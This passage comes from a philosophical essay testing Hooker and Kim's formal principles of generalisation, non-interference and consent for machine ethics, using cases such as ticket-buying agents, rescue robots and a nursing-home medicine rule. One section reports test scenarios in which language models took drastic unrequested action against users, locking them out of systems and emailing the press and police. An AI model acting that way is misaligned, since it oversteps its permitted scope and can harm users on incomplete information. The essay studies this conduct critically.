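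The formula also answers an objection from Hegel. Kant had argued against keeping money that someone has deposited with you, because if everyone did so there would be no deposits. Hegel replied that a world without deposits contains no contradiction. That is true, but the cheat's plan requires a deposit to keep, and the formula tests that plan in a world where nobody makes deposits.

But a reason is different from a purpose, which matters for an objection by the philosopher F. H. Bradley. If everyone helped the poor, nobody would be poor, so the rule of helping the poor seems to make itself impossible to follow. Korsgaard answers that the helper's purpose is to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty achieves it. Hooker and Kim cannot give this answer without changing the formula. If I give money because someone near me is poor, and universal giving would end poverty, then C(a) would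 be false and my generosity would fail the test for the same formal reason as the theft. The obvious repair is to ignore the loss of a reason when the agent's purpose has been achieved anyway, but the formula has no term for the agent's purpose.

In *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, Stapleford (2007) argues that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text than Korsgaard's, and that she misunderstands the role of teleology. Hooker and Kim don't need to settle this dispute, since they don't claim to follow Kant's text, but they do need to decide whether purposes count in the generalisation test.

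### Indifference to people in need

Kant thought a maxim could fail in a second way, when a world governed by it is possible but nobody could rationally will such a world. McDonald uses O'Neill's terms for the two failures. A plan has a conceptual inconsistency if I cannot conceive of acting on it in a world where everyone has it, and a volitional inconsistency if I can conceive of this but cannot rationally will it.

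The standard example of volitional inconsistency is refusing to help people. Suppose my plan is to do nothing when someone needs help and helping would be a nuisance. If everyone had this plan, some people would still need help, helping them would still be a nuisance, and I could still do nothing. C(a) and A(a) would both be true, so the plan passes the test. Kant granted that such a world could exist, but objected that no one could rationally will it.

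McDonald concludes that the formula misses volitional inconsistencies and so cannot condemn indifference. This is correct, because the formula concerns only what the agent a can rationally believe to be possible, not what a can will.

Korsgaard suggests that one might fill the gap by appealing to purposes that belong to any will at all, such as being effective in pursuing its ends. People would pursue their ends less effectively in a world where nobody helped anybody. Hooker and Kim could therefore require that the agent a still be able to pursue a's ends effectively if everyone had the plan. They would then have to show that every rational agent must care about this, including a rich and reckless person who would rather risk going without help. Korsgaard leaves open exactly which purposes are essential and how to prove that they are.

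McDonald's objection weakens the formula more than it weakens the whole scheme, because the utilitarian principle in the 2018 and 2021 papers will often require an agent to help.

### Harmless plans that fail

Many innocent plans depend on other people doing something else. A driver who turns down a clear country lane to avoid a jam on the main road does nothing wrong, even though the lane would fill up and the reason for taking it would disappear if everyone in the jam did the same.

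The requirement to state a plan as generally as possible helps here. This driver would take any road that was quickest. If everyone did that, traffic would spread out over the roads, and a driver could still find a quickest one. Korsgaard discusses a similar case, a person who becomes a doctor to make a living, which not everyone could do. She recommends specifying what the person wants from the profession. Everyone could have the plan "I will do work that suits me and that people will pay for".

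This doesn't help when the agent's reason is to get ahead of other people. In *Case Study*, Prabhumoye, Boldt and colleagues (2020) apply the generalisation principle to a researcher who plagiarises a conference paper, expecting it to bring 100 citations and a better chance of a job. They argue that if every researcher who wanted a better profile did this, each would gain 100 citations, and those citations would no longer help anyone get a job.

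But suppose the researcher writes an honest paper for the same reward. If everyone did that, they would all gain 100 citations and the advantage would again vanish, so the argument counts against honest work as much as against plagiarism.

The plagiarist's other reason gives a better argument. The plagiarist expects to get away with it because the conference trusts its authors and doesn't check for plagiarism. If plagiarism became common, the conference would start checking, which wouldn't hurt honest authors. Hooker's argument against cheating in exams is also partly good. He says that if everyone cheated, either the school would crack down or grades would become meaningless. The point about a crackdown is good because it would affect only the cheats, but the point about grades is bad because they would become just as meaningless if everyone studied hard enough to get top marks.

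According to Korsgaard, the test forbids actions that work only because they are exceptional. Cheating is exceptional because other people hold back from it, and the cheat exploits their restraint. The test treats coming top of the class the same way because it is also exceptional, even though it needn't exploit anybody.

### Wrongs that pass

Other plans pass the test when they should fail. Suppose I find a wallet in an empty street and keep the cash, because I would like the money and nobody will ever know. If everyone who found a wallet did this, people would be more upset about losing their wallets, but they would still carry them and lose them, so I could still keep the cash for the same reasons. Unlike the thief in the shop, I don't rely on people leaving goods unguarded out of trust.

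Hooker and Kim can say that the generalisation principle is only a necessary condition and that another principle may rule out keeping the wallet. Prabhumoye and colleagues define an action as ethical *if and only if* everyone could conceivably do it for the same reasons, so they must count keeping the wallet as ethical.

In *On What Matters*, Derek Parfit raised the problem of rare wrongs. *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010) quotes his example of a thief who steals a wallet from a woman wearing white and eating strawberries when she has just reached the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. The thief's maxim is to act in exactly this way whenever possible. Almost nobody will ever have the chance, so universalising the maxim would make almost no difference and the theft passes the test.

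As with the lie to the left-handed tax inspector, the generality requirement rules out theft by anyone who would also have robbed a woman in blue. It doesn't rule out theft by someone who sincerely has the strawberry plan, and it seems odd that an obsession should make a theft more acceptable.

Parfit's mixed maxims objection is more awkward for Hooker and Kim, because it uses the demand for generality against them. In an example from *The mixed maxims objection to Kant*, my policy is to increase my wealth by every safe means. This leads me to cheat a customer, but also to repay a loan, because defaulting would ruin my credit. If the policy fails the test and every act based on it is wrong, then repaying the loan is wrong.

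Hooker and Kim's formal rule about generality avoids this result because it compares only plans for the same action. On Tuesday, the plan to test is to repay a loan when repaying is the safest way to increase my wealth, and everyone can adopt that plan. In the ambulance example, however, they also generalised the action, from taking route Z to taking the best route. If that is allowed, they need a reason not to go as far as "do whatever safely increases my wealth", and they don't give one.

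In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) says that acts like my repayment have no moral worth but are not contrary to duty. His own solution is to revise Kant's formula so that it appeals to what everyone could rationally will, and no longer to maxims in the sense that covers policies. According to Sarkar, in *Universal Law*, Parfit believed that this revision escapes both of his objections. Hooker and Kim cannot adopt it without losing their argument for the principle, because that argument starts from the agent's reasons.

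Some Kantians still appeal to maxims but say that an action is permissible if *some* permissible maxim would have supported it, whatever the agent's actual maxim was. This makes Tuesday's repayment permissible. But it may also permit any theft of a wallet from the woman with the strawberries, so its defenders need a further rule about which maxims count. *Obligatory Actions, Obligatory Maxims* (Kahn, 2020) argues that the recent replies to the mixed maxims objection all fail, and develops another from Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals*.

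### "What if everyone did that?"

The everyday version of the question is usually about bad results. Marcus Singer developed it in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961). Roughly, if the consequences would be undesirable if everyone did something, nobody ought to do it without a special justification. Singer added that the argument doesn't apply when the consequences would also be undesirable if nobody did it. If everyone became a doctor we would starve, but we would also be badly off with no doctors, so nothing follows about whether I may become one.

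Suppose I cut across a lawn to save a minute. If everyone did so, the grass would die, so by Singer's argument I need a justification for crossing. I may cross under Hooker and Kim's test, which concerns my reasons, because my only reason is to save a minute and the short cut would still do that if the lawn were bare mud. John Stuart Mill thought that Kant's own arguments were of the same kind as Singer's, and showed only that no one would choose the consequences of universal wrongdoing. Korsgaard rejects that reading because it assumes that a rational person opposes bad consequences for everyone, which is close to what Kant was trying to prove.

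David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that generalising about results adds nothing to judging each act by its own results. On his account, the two methods always agree once the description of an act includes everything that affects its results, including what other people do. Suppose the lawn can survive 20 crossings a day. If only five other people use it, my act is fully described as "crossing a lawn that five others cross", and the grass would be fine if everyone did only that. If 20 people already cross, one more crossing does damage, and so does the general practice of adding crossings to a lawn at its limit.

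This argument has less force against Hooker and Kim, because the agent's reasons determine the description. Still, a person's reason for crossing the lawn may really include the fact that fewer than 20 people have crossed it that day. The plan passes if people arrive one at a time and can see the count, because the twenty-first stays off the grass. It fails if everyone decides at the same moment, because they all see an untouched lawn and walk across it.

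### Many copies of one agent

Copies of the same software often decide at the same moment and on the same information. Suppose 10,000 copies of a company's shopping agent are trying to buy tickets for one concert. The ticket site can handle 20,000 requests a second. Each copy retries 50 times a second, because frequent retries will get its user a ticket sooner.

One copy uses 0.25 per cent of the site's capacity, which is harmless. All the copies together send 500,000 requests a second, 25 times the site's capacity. The site crashes or starts blocking automated buyers, and the plan fails because frequent retries no longer get anyone a ticket sooner.

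The other 9,999 copies really will do the same thing, because they run the same program, whereas in the case of the convenient lie we only supposed that everyone else would lie. A designer who applies the test is therefore partly forecasting the site's traffic when tickets go on sale. Hooker and Kim come close to this point when they say that the designer of an ambulance must find out what would happen if every ambulance followed the same neural network.

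"Everyone with the same reasons" may also include other companies' software. Prabhumoye and colleagues consider a question-answering system that is unsure of an answer but gives it without a warning, because the user will trust it. They argue that if all such systems did this, users would stop trusting them.

Suppose the ticket company slows its agent to one retry every two seconds. Its 10,000 copies then send 5,000 requests a second, which the site can easily handle. But ten rival companies each have 10,000 copies running for the same reason. If they all did the same, 110,000 copies would send 55,000 requests a second and overload the site. The ∀x in the formula covers the rivals, so the slower plan fails the test too. One retry every ten seconds would pass, because the copies would then send 11,000 requests a second. The company can check the forecast for its own copies in its logs, but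 it can only suppose what its rivals' copies would do, as in the example of the lie.

Identical copies can also interfere with one another by acting at the same time. If all 10,000 fail at the same moment and each waits exactly ten seconds, they all try again at the same moment. A random wait of between five and fifteen seconds spreads them out to about 1,000 requests a second. A rule to speed up whenever the site is quiet also works badly, because every copy would see a quiet site and speed up together.

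A copy may not know how many other copies exist. It could then rationally believe that it was one of only a few, which is all that ◇ requires, so its plan would pass the test. The designer has seen the sales figures and could not rationally believe this, which is a good reason to apply the test to the designer.

Lyons's argument also applies here. When the company releases an update, that one choice settles what 10,000 copies will do. Hooker and Kim's claim that every choice is a choice for all agents, though doubtful for a shoplifter, is almost literally true of the company and its own copies. Supposing that every copy follows the rule is then the same as predicting the update's results, which any careful engineer would do without a theory of ethics. The generalisation principle requires more of the company only because of the 100,000 copies that belong to its rivals.

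## The non-interference test

The non-interference test compares a plan with the different plans that other people already have, whereas the generalisation test compares it with copies of itself. An agent can have reasons that everyone could act on and still stop a particular person from doing what they had decided to do. According to Hooker and Kim, this generally happens through coercion, disabling injury, suppression of someone's rational faculties, or death.

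### Two versions of the formula

Suppose agent a has the plan C(a) ⇒ A(a) and agent b has the plan C′(b) ⇒ A′(b). In the 2018 version, *a* violates *b*'s autonomy when both of these hold:

- □P(C(a) ∧ C′(b)): it would be irrational for *a* to deny that both sets of reasons could apply together.
- □(A(a) ↪ ¬A′(b)): it would be irrational for *a* to deny that *a*'s action would block *b*'s.

The hooked arrow is Hooker and Kim's own symbol for interference, and it runs in only one direction. If I pull you off the street, my pulling interferes with your crossing, but they do not want to say that your crossing interferes with my pulling. They don't analyse interference any further because they think the idea is clear enough for practical purposes.

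In the 2021 version, Kim and colleagues define when two plans are consistent. With ∨ for "or", *a*'s plan is consistent with *b*'s when

◇P(A(a) ∧ A′(b)) ∨ ¬□P(C(a) ∧ C′(b))

So either *a* can rationally believe that both actions could happen, or *a* can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons could not both apply, in which case the actions would never conflict.

Kim and colleagues intend the right-hand side to describe reasons that exclude each other, as "it is raining" and "it is dry" do. McDonald takes it to be true whenever the two agents' reasons are different, which would make the test almost useless. A mugging would pass, for example, because the mugger wants money and the victim wants to get home.

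Under the 2021 formula, *a* violates *b*'s autonomy when *a* must believe that the reasons could coincide and that the actions could not. The only change from the 2018 condition is that mutual exclusion replaces the one-way arrow. If my pulling and your crossing cannot both happen, our plans are inconsistent with each other, and the formula alone no longer shows which of us is interfering.

### Crossing an empty road and a busy one

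You want to catch a bus from a stop across the street. No cars are coming, so you decide to cross. As you step out, I grab your arm and pull you back.

Suppose first that the road is empty. My reasons for pulling you back are that you want to reach the stop, the road is clear and you are stepping out. These are all consistent with your reasons, and pulling you back stops you from crossing, so I have violated your autonomy under either formula.

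Now suppose that a car is coming and you haven't noticed it. My reasons are that a car is coming and you are stepping out. Your plan applies only if no car is coming, so our reasons cannot both apply. I have used the same force on you as before, but neither formula counts this as a violation.

This verdict depends on your condition for crossing being that no car is coming, not that you see no car. If your plan were "cross when I see no car", your reasons would apply, because you had seen none, and the rescue would violate your autonomy. But reasons have to be jointly sufficient, and seeing no car was not sufficient for you. You would have stayed on the pavement if someone had told you about a car behind the parked van. Pulling back a stunt performer who meant to run in front of the car, however, does block their plan.

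### A bomb in a crowd

Someone who throws a bomb into a crowd of 200 people seems to escape the test. Not knowing whom the bomb will hurt, the thrower can rationally believe that any given person will get home, but cannot rationally believe that all 200 will.

Hooker and Kim therefore extend the principle to groups and call the result joint autonomy. Write aᵢ for each member of the group, and ⋀ for "and" applied to all of them at once. Then *a* violates the group's joint autonomy when

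□P(C(a) ∧ ⋀Cᵢ(aᵢ)) ∧ □(A(a) ↪ ¬⋀Aᵢ(aᵢ))

The right-hand side means that *a* could not rationally deny that the action stops at least one of these people from acting as planned.

In a 2018 draft, Hooker adds that the group's plans must be compatible with one another. Otherwise, any action would count as interference. For example, if 200 people all plan to sit on a bus with 50 seats, someone else's eating breakfast would be incompatible with their plans, simply because they can't all sit down.

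Joint autonomy also applies to people who release products on a large scale. The head of a firm that sells a million cars does not know whom they will injure next year, but would be irrational to deny that they will injure somebody. Taken strictly, the principle would forbid selling the cars unless the people at risk had consented.

### Does interference contradict itself?

Hooker and Kim think interfering with someone's plan is self-contradictory. They argue that if I block your plan for certain reasons, I endorse your blocking mine for the same reasons, so I decide both to carry out my plan and not to.

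Suppose I push to the front of a queue because I am in a hurry. I must admit that anyone else in a hurry would be justified in pushing past me. If to "endorse" their doing so means only to admit this, then I do endorse it, but that alone is not a contradiction, because I can think others are justified in stopping me and still intend to go ahead. A tennis player who plans to win the next point also thinks the opponent is justified in trying to prevent it.

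Planning to reach the front whatever happens contradicts planning to let other people push me back. I can remove the contradiction by adding an exception, so that I plan to push to the front unless someone in a greater hurry pushes me back. Hooker and Kim allow exceptions that remove conflicts, as with the patient who plans to travel if surgery causes no complications. A bully who gives way to stronger bullies is therefore consistent.

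In the 2018 paper, Hooker and Kim also start from the idea that each agent legislates for all agents. They argue that a set of rules for everyone is rational only if no rule interferes with another, so an agent who adopts an interfering plan makes the set incompatible. But "compatible" could mean that everyone can follow the rules, or that everyone can also succeed. In tennis, both players can follow the rule that they must try to win, although only one can succeed. If it is enough that everyone can follow the rules, rational rules may include contests. If everyone must also succeed, Hooker and Kim have assumed the non-interference principle instead of deriving it.

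I think the argument supports a weaker principle of reciprocity. If I block your plans for certain reasons, I have to accept that anyone with the same reasons may block mine. A designer who lets a delivery robot shove pedestrians aside has to accept being shoved by other people's robots, which some designers might be willing to do.

### Stopping only the wrongdoing

The non-interference principle protects only ethical plans. Hooker and Kim deny that unethical behaviour is really action, so stopping it does not violate the principle.

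Under the interference principle, coercion must prevent *only* the unethical behaviour. Grabbing a phone thief's arm meets this condition. But a robot may not lock its owner in a closet to stop them from entering false numbers on a tax form, because this would also prevent everything else the owner had planned, most of which was innocent.

Hooker's draft describes milder ways of stopping the tax cheat, such as tipping off the government or hiding the form so that the cheat can't post it. Hiding the form may be wrong because it is deceptive, but it doesn't violate autonomy. The draft also describes a household robot that wrecks the living-room furniture between mopping the kitchen and cleaning the toilet. Its owner can install a fix that halts the robot whenever it starts wrecking the furniture, without interfering with its cleaning.

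It is harder to restrain people this precisely. Hooker acknowledges that prison interferes with many ethical plans, and declines to judge when it is justified. He allows restraint to go beyond stopping the wrongdoing only where the wrongdoer has implicitly consented to it. For example, a burglar implicitly consents to being tied up if he would do the same to someone wrecking his house.

The tip-off is hard to reconcile with the nursing home case, where the robot's report counted as interference because the staff would respond by confining the patient. If the tax office would respond by having the cheat imprisoned, the tip-off also blocks far more than a false tax return. It is easier to defend if the office will only correct the return. Whether reporting someone is minimal interference therefore depends on what the recipient will do with the report.

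### Plans that condemn each other

Kim and colleagues count a plan as unethical if it fails the generalisation or utilitarian principle, or if it interferes with a plan that passes both, "and so on recursively". Judging a plan can therefore require applying the same test to the plans it interferes with.

The test works well in a case of self-defence. The attacker's plan fails the generalisation principle, so I may block it. If the attacker's friend tries to hold me back, the friend is interfering with an ethical plan. That makes the friend's plan unethical, so a bystander may stop the friend. Each later verdict depends on an earlier one, and the chain ends with the verdict on the attacker's plan.

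Other chains never end. Suppose two neighbours share a gate. One plans to lock it every night to keep a dog in, and the other plans to prop it open every night to wheel a bicycle through. Suppose also that both plans pass the generalisation principle and do equal good. Each plan is ethical only if the other is not. The definition is satisfied if we call either plan ethical and the other unethical, and it gives no reason for choosing between them.

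The test can become impossible to satisfy with three people. For example, three market traders, A, B and C, might have stalls in a ring and each plan to spread goods over the next one's pitch, so that A blocks B, B blocks C and C blocks A. If A's plan is ethical, B's must be unethical, since otherwise A would be blocking an ethical plan. B's plan can be unethical only if C's is ethical. But C's plan blocks A's, which we assumed was ethical, so C's must be unethical, which is a contradiction. Assuming that A's plan is unethical also leads to a contradiction.

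The 2021 formula makes loops much more common. Because inconsistency is mutual, any two conflicting plans that pass the other tests form a loop like the one at the gate. Even on the empty road, your crossing is inconsistent with my pulling you back. Under the 2018 formula, with its one-way arrow, my pulling blocks your crossing but not the reverse, so only my plan is unethical. That verdict depends on the notion of interference, which Hooker and Kim chose not to analyse.

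The utilitarian principle can't settle the matter, even though pulling you back from an empty road does nobody any good. It compares only actions that have already passed the other two tests, so we would need to know which plans respect autonomy before we could apply it.

To deal with the loops, a programmer could first condemn the plans that fail the generalisation principle. The programmer would then protect every remaining plan that blocks nothing or blocks only condemned plans, and condemn every plan that blocks a protected one, repeating these two steps until nothing changes. This settles the case of the attacker and the friend. It leaves the gate and the market undecided, so someone has to apply another rule to them, such as one based on who owns the gate.

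### Machines that misjudge people

A machine that intervenes against wrongdoing has to judge whether a person's plan is unethical. The non-interference principle makes that judgment dangerously easy, because it restrains the machine only when the machine must believe that the plan is ethical. Suppose an accounting assistant finds that a clerk plans to make payments that could be bribes or ordinary commission, and the evidence supports either view. Because the assistant can rationally believe that they are bribes, it is not constrained to believe that the clerk's plan is ethical, and the principle does not forbid it to block the payments.

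This gives the benefit of the doubt to the machine instead of the clerk. A designer could reverse this by letting the machine interfere only when it is rationally constrained to believe that the plan is *unethical*. The machine could still grab the arm of someone whose hand is in a stranger's pocket, but it could not interfere with the payments.

Unlike the machine, the designer writes a rule for many people. Suppose 1,000 of an assistant's million users appear to be committing fraud, and 950 of them are. The designer can't tell which 50 are innocent, but would be irrational to deny that some are. A rule that locks all 1,000 out of their accounts therefore violates joint autonomy, for the same reason the bomb does. So a machine may satisfy the principle when it wrongly locks out one user, even though the designer who told it to do so violates it.

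Language models have intervened unasked in tests. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities, press* quotes Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. In the scenarios it describes, users were committing egregious wrongdoing, and the model could run commands on a computer and had been told something like "take initiative". It frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending bulk emails to the media and law enforcement. Earlier models did this too, but less readily.

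According to BGR, Anthropic warned that such interventions could go wrong if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. Willison quotes the company's advice to be careful with instructions that invite this behaviour in ethically questionable settings.

Other companies' models behave similarly. Dubach, in *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*, describes SnitchBench, which tests what models do when given evidence of fraud and an email tool. Willison ran it and found that almost all of them would report the fraud to the authorities. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) found that telling a model to act morally made it report more often, and giving it a more complicated task made it report less often.

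A milder response is for the model to tell its own user. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) examines whether models do this when they come across a concealed message. Some of the messages contain harmful instructions, such as to cancel a reservation or approve an invoice without permission.

These responses fare differently under the interference principle. Locking users out of a system also stops their honest work, just as locking the tax cheat in a closet would. Emailing law enforcement is like the tip-off, in that how much it interferes depends on how the police respond. A bulk email to the media is harder to justify, since the publicity may ruin the plans of colleagues who did nothing wrong. Telling the user about a hidden message blocks only the plan of whoever hid it.

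A model that usually reaches the right moral verdict may still misunderstand the people it judges. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) uses stories about a hospital doctor who learns of a problem and either keeps quiet or informs the compliance department, the authorities or a newspaper. Models judged much as people do but attributed different motives to the doctor. This matters for the non-interference test because someone's reasons are part of their plan, so a model that gets the reasons wrong is assessing the wrong plan.

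### The last slice of brie

McDonald objects that the test is too restrictive. Suppose two guests at a party want the last slice of brie. One reaches the table first and takes it, which thwarts the other's plan but isn't wrong. Both guests can have their reasons at once, but they can't both eat the slice, so under the test each plan appears to violate the other guest's autonomy. Much of ordinary life works this way, including applying for a job and bidding at an auction.

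Hooker and Kim could reply that the guests' plans are conditional, since a polite guest plans to eat the slice only if nobody else gets there first. Two guests can't both get there first, so their reasons exclude each other, as in the example of the oncoming car. Hooker's idea of implied consent gives the same result, because each guest would have taken the slice from the other.

However, the same reply can excuse robbery. Suppose a robber's plan is to take money from anyone weaker. I plan to keep my wallet, but I would hand it over if someone stronger demanded it. A complete list of my reasons for keeping it must therefore include "nobody stronger is demanding it". This condition can't be true when the robber's reasons apply, so the two plans are consistent and the robbery passes the test.

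The two cases differ because the guests accept a rule of first come, first served, whereas I merely submit to the robber. But the formula has no term for this difference. The robber's threat is my reason for handing over the wallet, just as the other guest's arrival is a reason to leave the brie.

The generalisation principle may still condemn the robbery, since people would carry less money if they expected to be robbed. But a principle of non-interference should be able to explain by itself what is wrong with robbery. It has trouble doing so partly because Hooker and Kim mostly discuss physical restraint, whereas a threat works by changing the victim's reasons for acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on coercion notes that it can be hard to tell whether earlier writers distinguished coercion from force or interference.

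### Wrongs that thwart no plan

The test also seems too permissive. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out and naps in your bed. He does no damage and leaves everything clean. You would have preferred him to stay away, but you weren't planning to use the bed, so he has thwarted none of your plans.

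Hooker and Kim have a good reason for leaving preferences out of the test. People have preferences about almost everything, including whom their neighbours marry and what colour they paint the front door. If thwarting a preference violated autonomy, everybody would have a veto over everybody else. Hooker and Kim avoid this by holding that "a preference is not an action plan".

But it is easy to turn a preference into a plan. The nursing-home patient who wants her refusal kept secret has only a preference. If she hides the tablet under her mattress so that the staff won't find out, she has a plan, and the robot's report would thwart it. It would be odd if being more devious gave her a much stronger claim to secrecy.

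Hooker and Kim might say that the report doesn't stop her from hiding the tablet, only from getting the result she wanted. But whether it stops her action depends on how we describe it. She can still carry it out if it is "hiding a tablet", but not if it is "keeping my refusal from the staff". The generality requirement largely solved Anscombe's problem of relevant descriptions for the agent's own plan, but the problem returns for everyone else's plans. To solve it the same way, the robot would have to know how the patient reasons.

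The generalisation principle probably rules out the stranger's nap, because homeowners would fit better locks if every tired person did this. But the main objection is surely that the bed was yours, which would apply even if homeowners kept their old locks.

### Starting from rights

Some philosophers avoid these difficulties by first deciding what rights each person has. On this account, my action wrongs you if it violates your rights, whether or not it upsets your plans. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* lists autonomy as a right separately from personal autonomy.

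Hillel Steiner argues in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) that a set of rights must be compossible, meaning that everyone can respect all of them at once. He ensures this by treating rights as something like property titles. If each title covers a particular thing at a particular time, no two people can have a claim to the same thing at the same time, so their duties never conflict.

This resolves the gate case if one neighbour owns the gate or the neighbours have agreed on the hours when each controls it. It also resolves the brie case, because the slice belonged to the host, who offered it to whichever guest took it first, so the slower guest never had a right to it. Robbery is wrong because the wallet is mine, regardless of how I would respond to a threat.

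Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009) develops Kant's idea that each person is entitled to be independent of other people's choices, consistently with the same freedom for everyone. You wrong me if you use or damage my body or property without my permission, but not if you merely change my surroundings so that my plan no longer works. If you open a better café across the road and mine closes, you haven't wronged me, because the customers didn't belong to me. A stranger who naps in my bed without permission does wrong me, because they have used my property, even if my plans are unaffected.

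The distinction between using what is mine and changing my surroundings also limits what people can demand from one another. Kim and colleagues treat a driver's failure to brake as a violation of a pedestrian's autonomy, so even an omission can interfere. Suppose a friend plans to drop in for dinner and I go out for the evening. My absence makes the dinner impossible, so under the test it could count as interference. Ripstein could answer that my friend had no right to decide how I spend my evening.

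A rights-based test would also be easier for a machine to apply in one respect, because a robot can find out who owns a gate without knowing what anybody intends to do with it. But someone has to assign the rights, and people dispute them. Hooker and Kim hope to avoid assigning rights, since plans and the reasons for them are matters of fact.

Hooker and Kim also deal with the unseen car better than a defender of strict rights does. If I have a strict right not to be touched without permission, pulling me out of the road violates it, and the defender has to say that I would have agreed or that the emergency excuses it. For Hooker and Kim, pulling me out needs no excuse, because I never planned to cross in front of a car.

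### Penalties for side effects

Engineers have approached a similar problem without any theory of plans or rights. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, and may cause damage in doing so. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may knock over a vase in its path, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward.

One solution is to subtract a penalty when an action changes what remains achievable. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed such a method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's reward becomes

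R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* now stands for an action rather than an agent, and R is the original reward. Each Qᵢ measures how well the agent could later achieve some other goal *i*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. Breaking the vase would leave the agent less able to achieve any goal that involves the vase, so the penalty reduces its reward.

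This formula measures the agent's own abilities as a substitute for measuring other people's. *Be Considerate*, by Alamdari and colleagues (2022), accounts for others directly by adjusting the agent's reward according to how much future reward others in the environment can expect.

A hospital robot might gain 3 points by leaving its trolley in a corridor, where five nurses would each lose 1 point because of it. With λ at 1, the penalty is 5 and the robot takes the trolley away. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is 2.5 and the robot leaves it there. Even with λ at 1, the robot would block the corridor if it gained 6 points. This method allows interference when the agent gains enough from it, whereas the non-interference principle forbids it however much the agent would gain.

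Such a robot wouldn't need information about anyone's plans. It would leave you alone on the empty road, because pulling you back might make you miss the bus, and it would pull you away from the car, because being run over would take away far more of your options. But it would incur a penalty for stopping a thief, since the thief loses something too. To exclude thieves' losses from the penalty, an engineer would need to define an unethical plan, which brings back the recursion. And a robot that used your bed as carefully as Ripstein's stranger would incur no penalty, because you could still do everything you could have done before.

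## Informed consent as permission to interfere

A principle of non-interference has to explain why a surgeon may cut someone open, or a removal firm empty someone's house, if that person has agreed. According to Hooker and Kim, consent changes the person's own plan, so the interference no longer conflicts with it.

### How consent changes a plan

Suppose I am the patient in Hooker and Kim's surgery example and have signed the release. I now plan to travel only if there are no complications, so my plan no longer includes travelling if they arise.

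The 2018 paper by Hooker and Kim gives the general form. Suppose a person *b* agrees that someone may block action A in circumstances B. Any rational plan of *b*'s that leads to A must then look like this:

¬B(b) ∧ C(b) ⇒ A(b)

So *b* does A only if the other reasons, C, apply and circumstances B do not. Someone who blocks A only in B cannot conflict with this plan, because a conflict would require B to be both true and false. The same reasoning excused the rescuer who pulled a pedestrian out of the path of a car. The pedestrian's plan contained the condition "no car is coming" from the start, whereas the patient adds a condition by consenting.

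A person who consents to possible interference makes their plan conditional on the interference not happening. Kim and colleagues put this a little loosely in 2019, when they wrote that consenting amounts to adding the possibility of interference to the plan's conditions. The possibility itself can't be the condition, because complications are possible even in an operation that goes well. In 2021, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson applied the idea to drug trials. They count giving someone a drug that turns out to be harmful as a form of coercion, but consider it permissible if the volunteer knew that the drug might cause illness.

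In the surgery example, the robot can rationally believe that this operation won't spoil my trip, because most operations cause no complications. The non-interference formula would therefore not require my consent to that risk. It would require my consent to the anaesthetic, because the robot could not rationally deny that the anaesthetic will stop me from doing anything else that morning. Joint autonomy means that the designer needs consent to the risk as well, since some patients are bound to miss their trips over 10,000 operations.

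### Checking the medicine rule

Hooker and Kim's 2018 paper checks a rule for a patient who loses certain privileges if the supervisor hears that she has refused her medicine. Suppose the privilege is leaving the nursing home, and write:

- M: the patient took her medicine on time.
- K: she gave informed consent to the reporting policy.
- W: she wants to go out.
- R: the robot reports her refusal.
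- G: she goes out.

The robot's original rule is ¬M ⇒ R. A patient who never agreed to the policy may plan to go out even though she hasn't taken the medicine (¬K ∧ ¬M ∧ W ⇒ G).

The rule violates the patient's autonomy if the designer must believe that R would block G and that both sets of reasons could apply together. R would block G because the staff would keep her indoors. Both sets of reasons apply whenever a patient who never agreed refuses her medicine and wants to go out, so the rule fails.

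The restricted rule is K ∧ ¬M ⇒ R. The report would still block the outing, so everything depends on whether the reasons could apply together. Hooker and Kim consider two plans that a patient who knows about the policy might have:

- M ∧ W ⇒ G: she goes out after taking her medicine. The rule applies only if she hasn't taken it, so the reasons contradict each other.
- ¬K ∧ ¬M ∧ W ⇒ G: she goes out without taking it, provided that she never agreed to the policy. The rule applies only if she did agree, so the reasons again contradict each other.

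The restricted rule passes the check, but the check leaves out a patient who signed the form and plans to go out anyway. Her plan is ¬M ∧ W ⇒ G, and its reasons are compatible with the rule's. Hooker and Kim exclude this plan by saying that a rational plan must include the condition ¬K.

Suppose she signed the form two years ago and has forgotten it. She refuses her tablet and puts on her coat. If consent works by changing the plan a person actually has, it no longer permits the report, because her present plan contains no such condition and the report would interfere with it. If consent instead limits the plans she can rationally have, the report is permissible whatever she now intends. The formal check depends on the second view, although the story about the traveller suggests the first.

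The wording of K causes a related problem, because "She gave informed consent" remains true even if she stands at the door and says she takes it back. *The Heart of the Matter* (Burton, Clayville and colleagues) explains that in American medicine, consent records a conversation, and patients can change their minds at any point before or during a procedure.

Millar (2016), in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, imagines a patient, Jane, whose implanted defibrillator has saved her life twice in almost ten years. She is now dying of cancer and wants it turned off so that it won't shock her painfully as she dies, but her physician refuses. A rule that required only past consent would let the device go on shocking her. K should therefore mean that the person has consented and has not withdrawn her consent.

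### What makes consent valid

Hooker and Kim set three conditions for informed consent. The patient must understand what will happen if she refuses her medicine. They suggest that staff discuss this with her instead of handing her papers to sign. She must also have realistic alternatives to consenting. In the 2019 article they add that giving consent must itself be a coherent plan.

The condition about options helps with the robber whose threat the non-interference formula didn't rule out. I haven't consented to the robbery, because the robber left me no realistic alternative.

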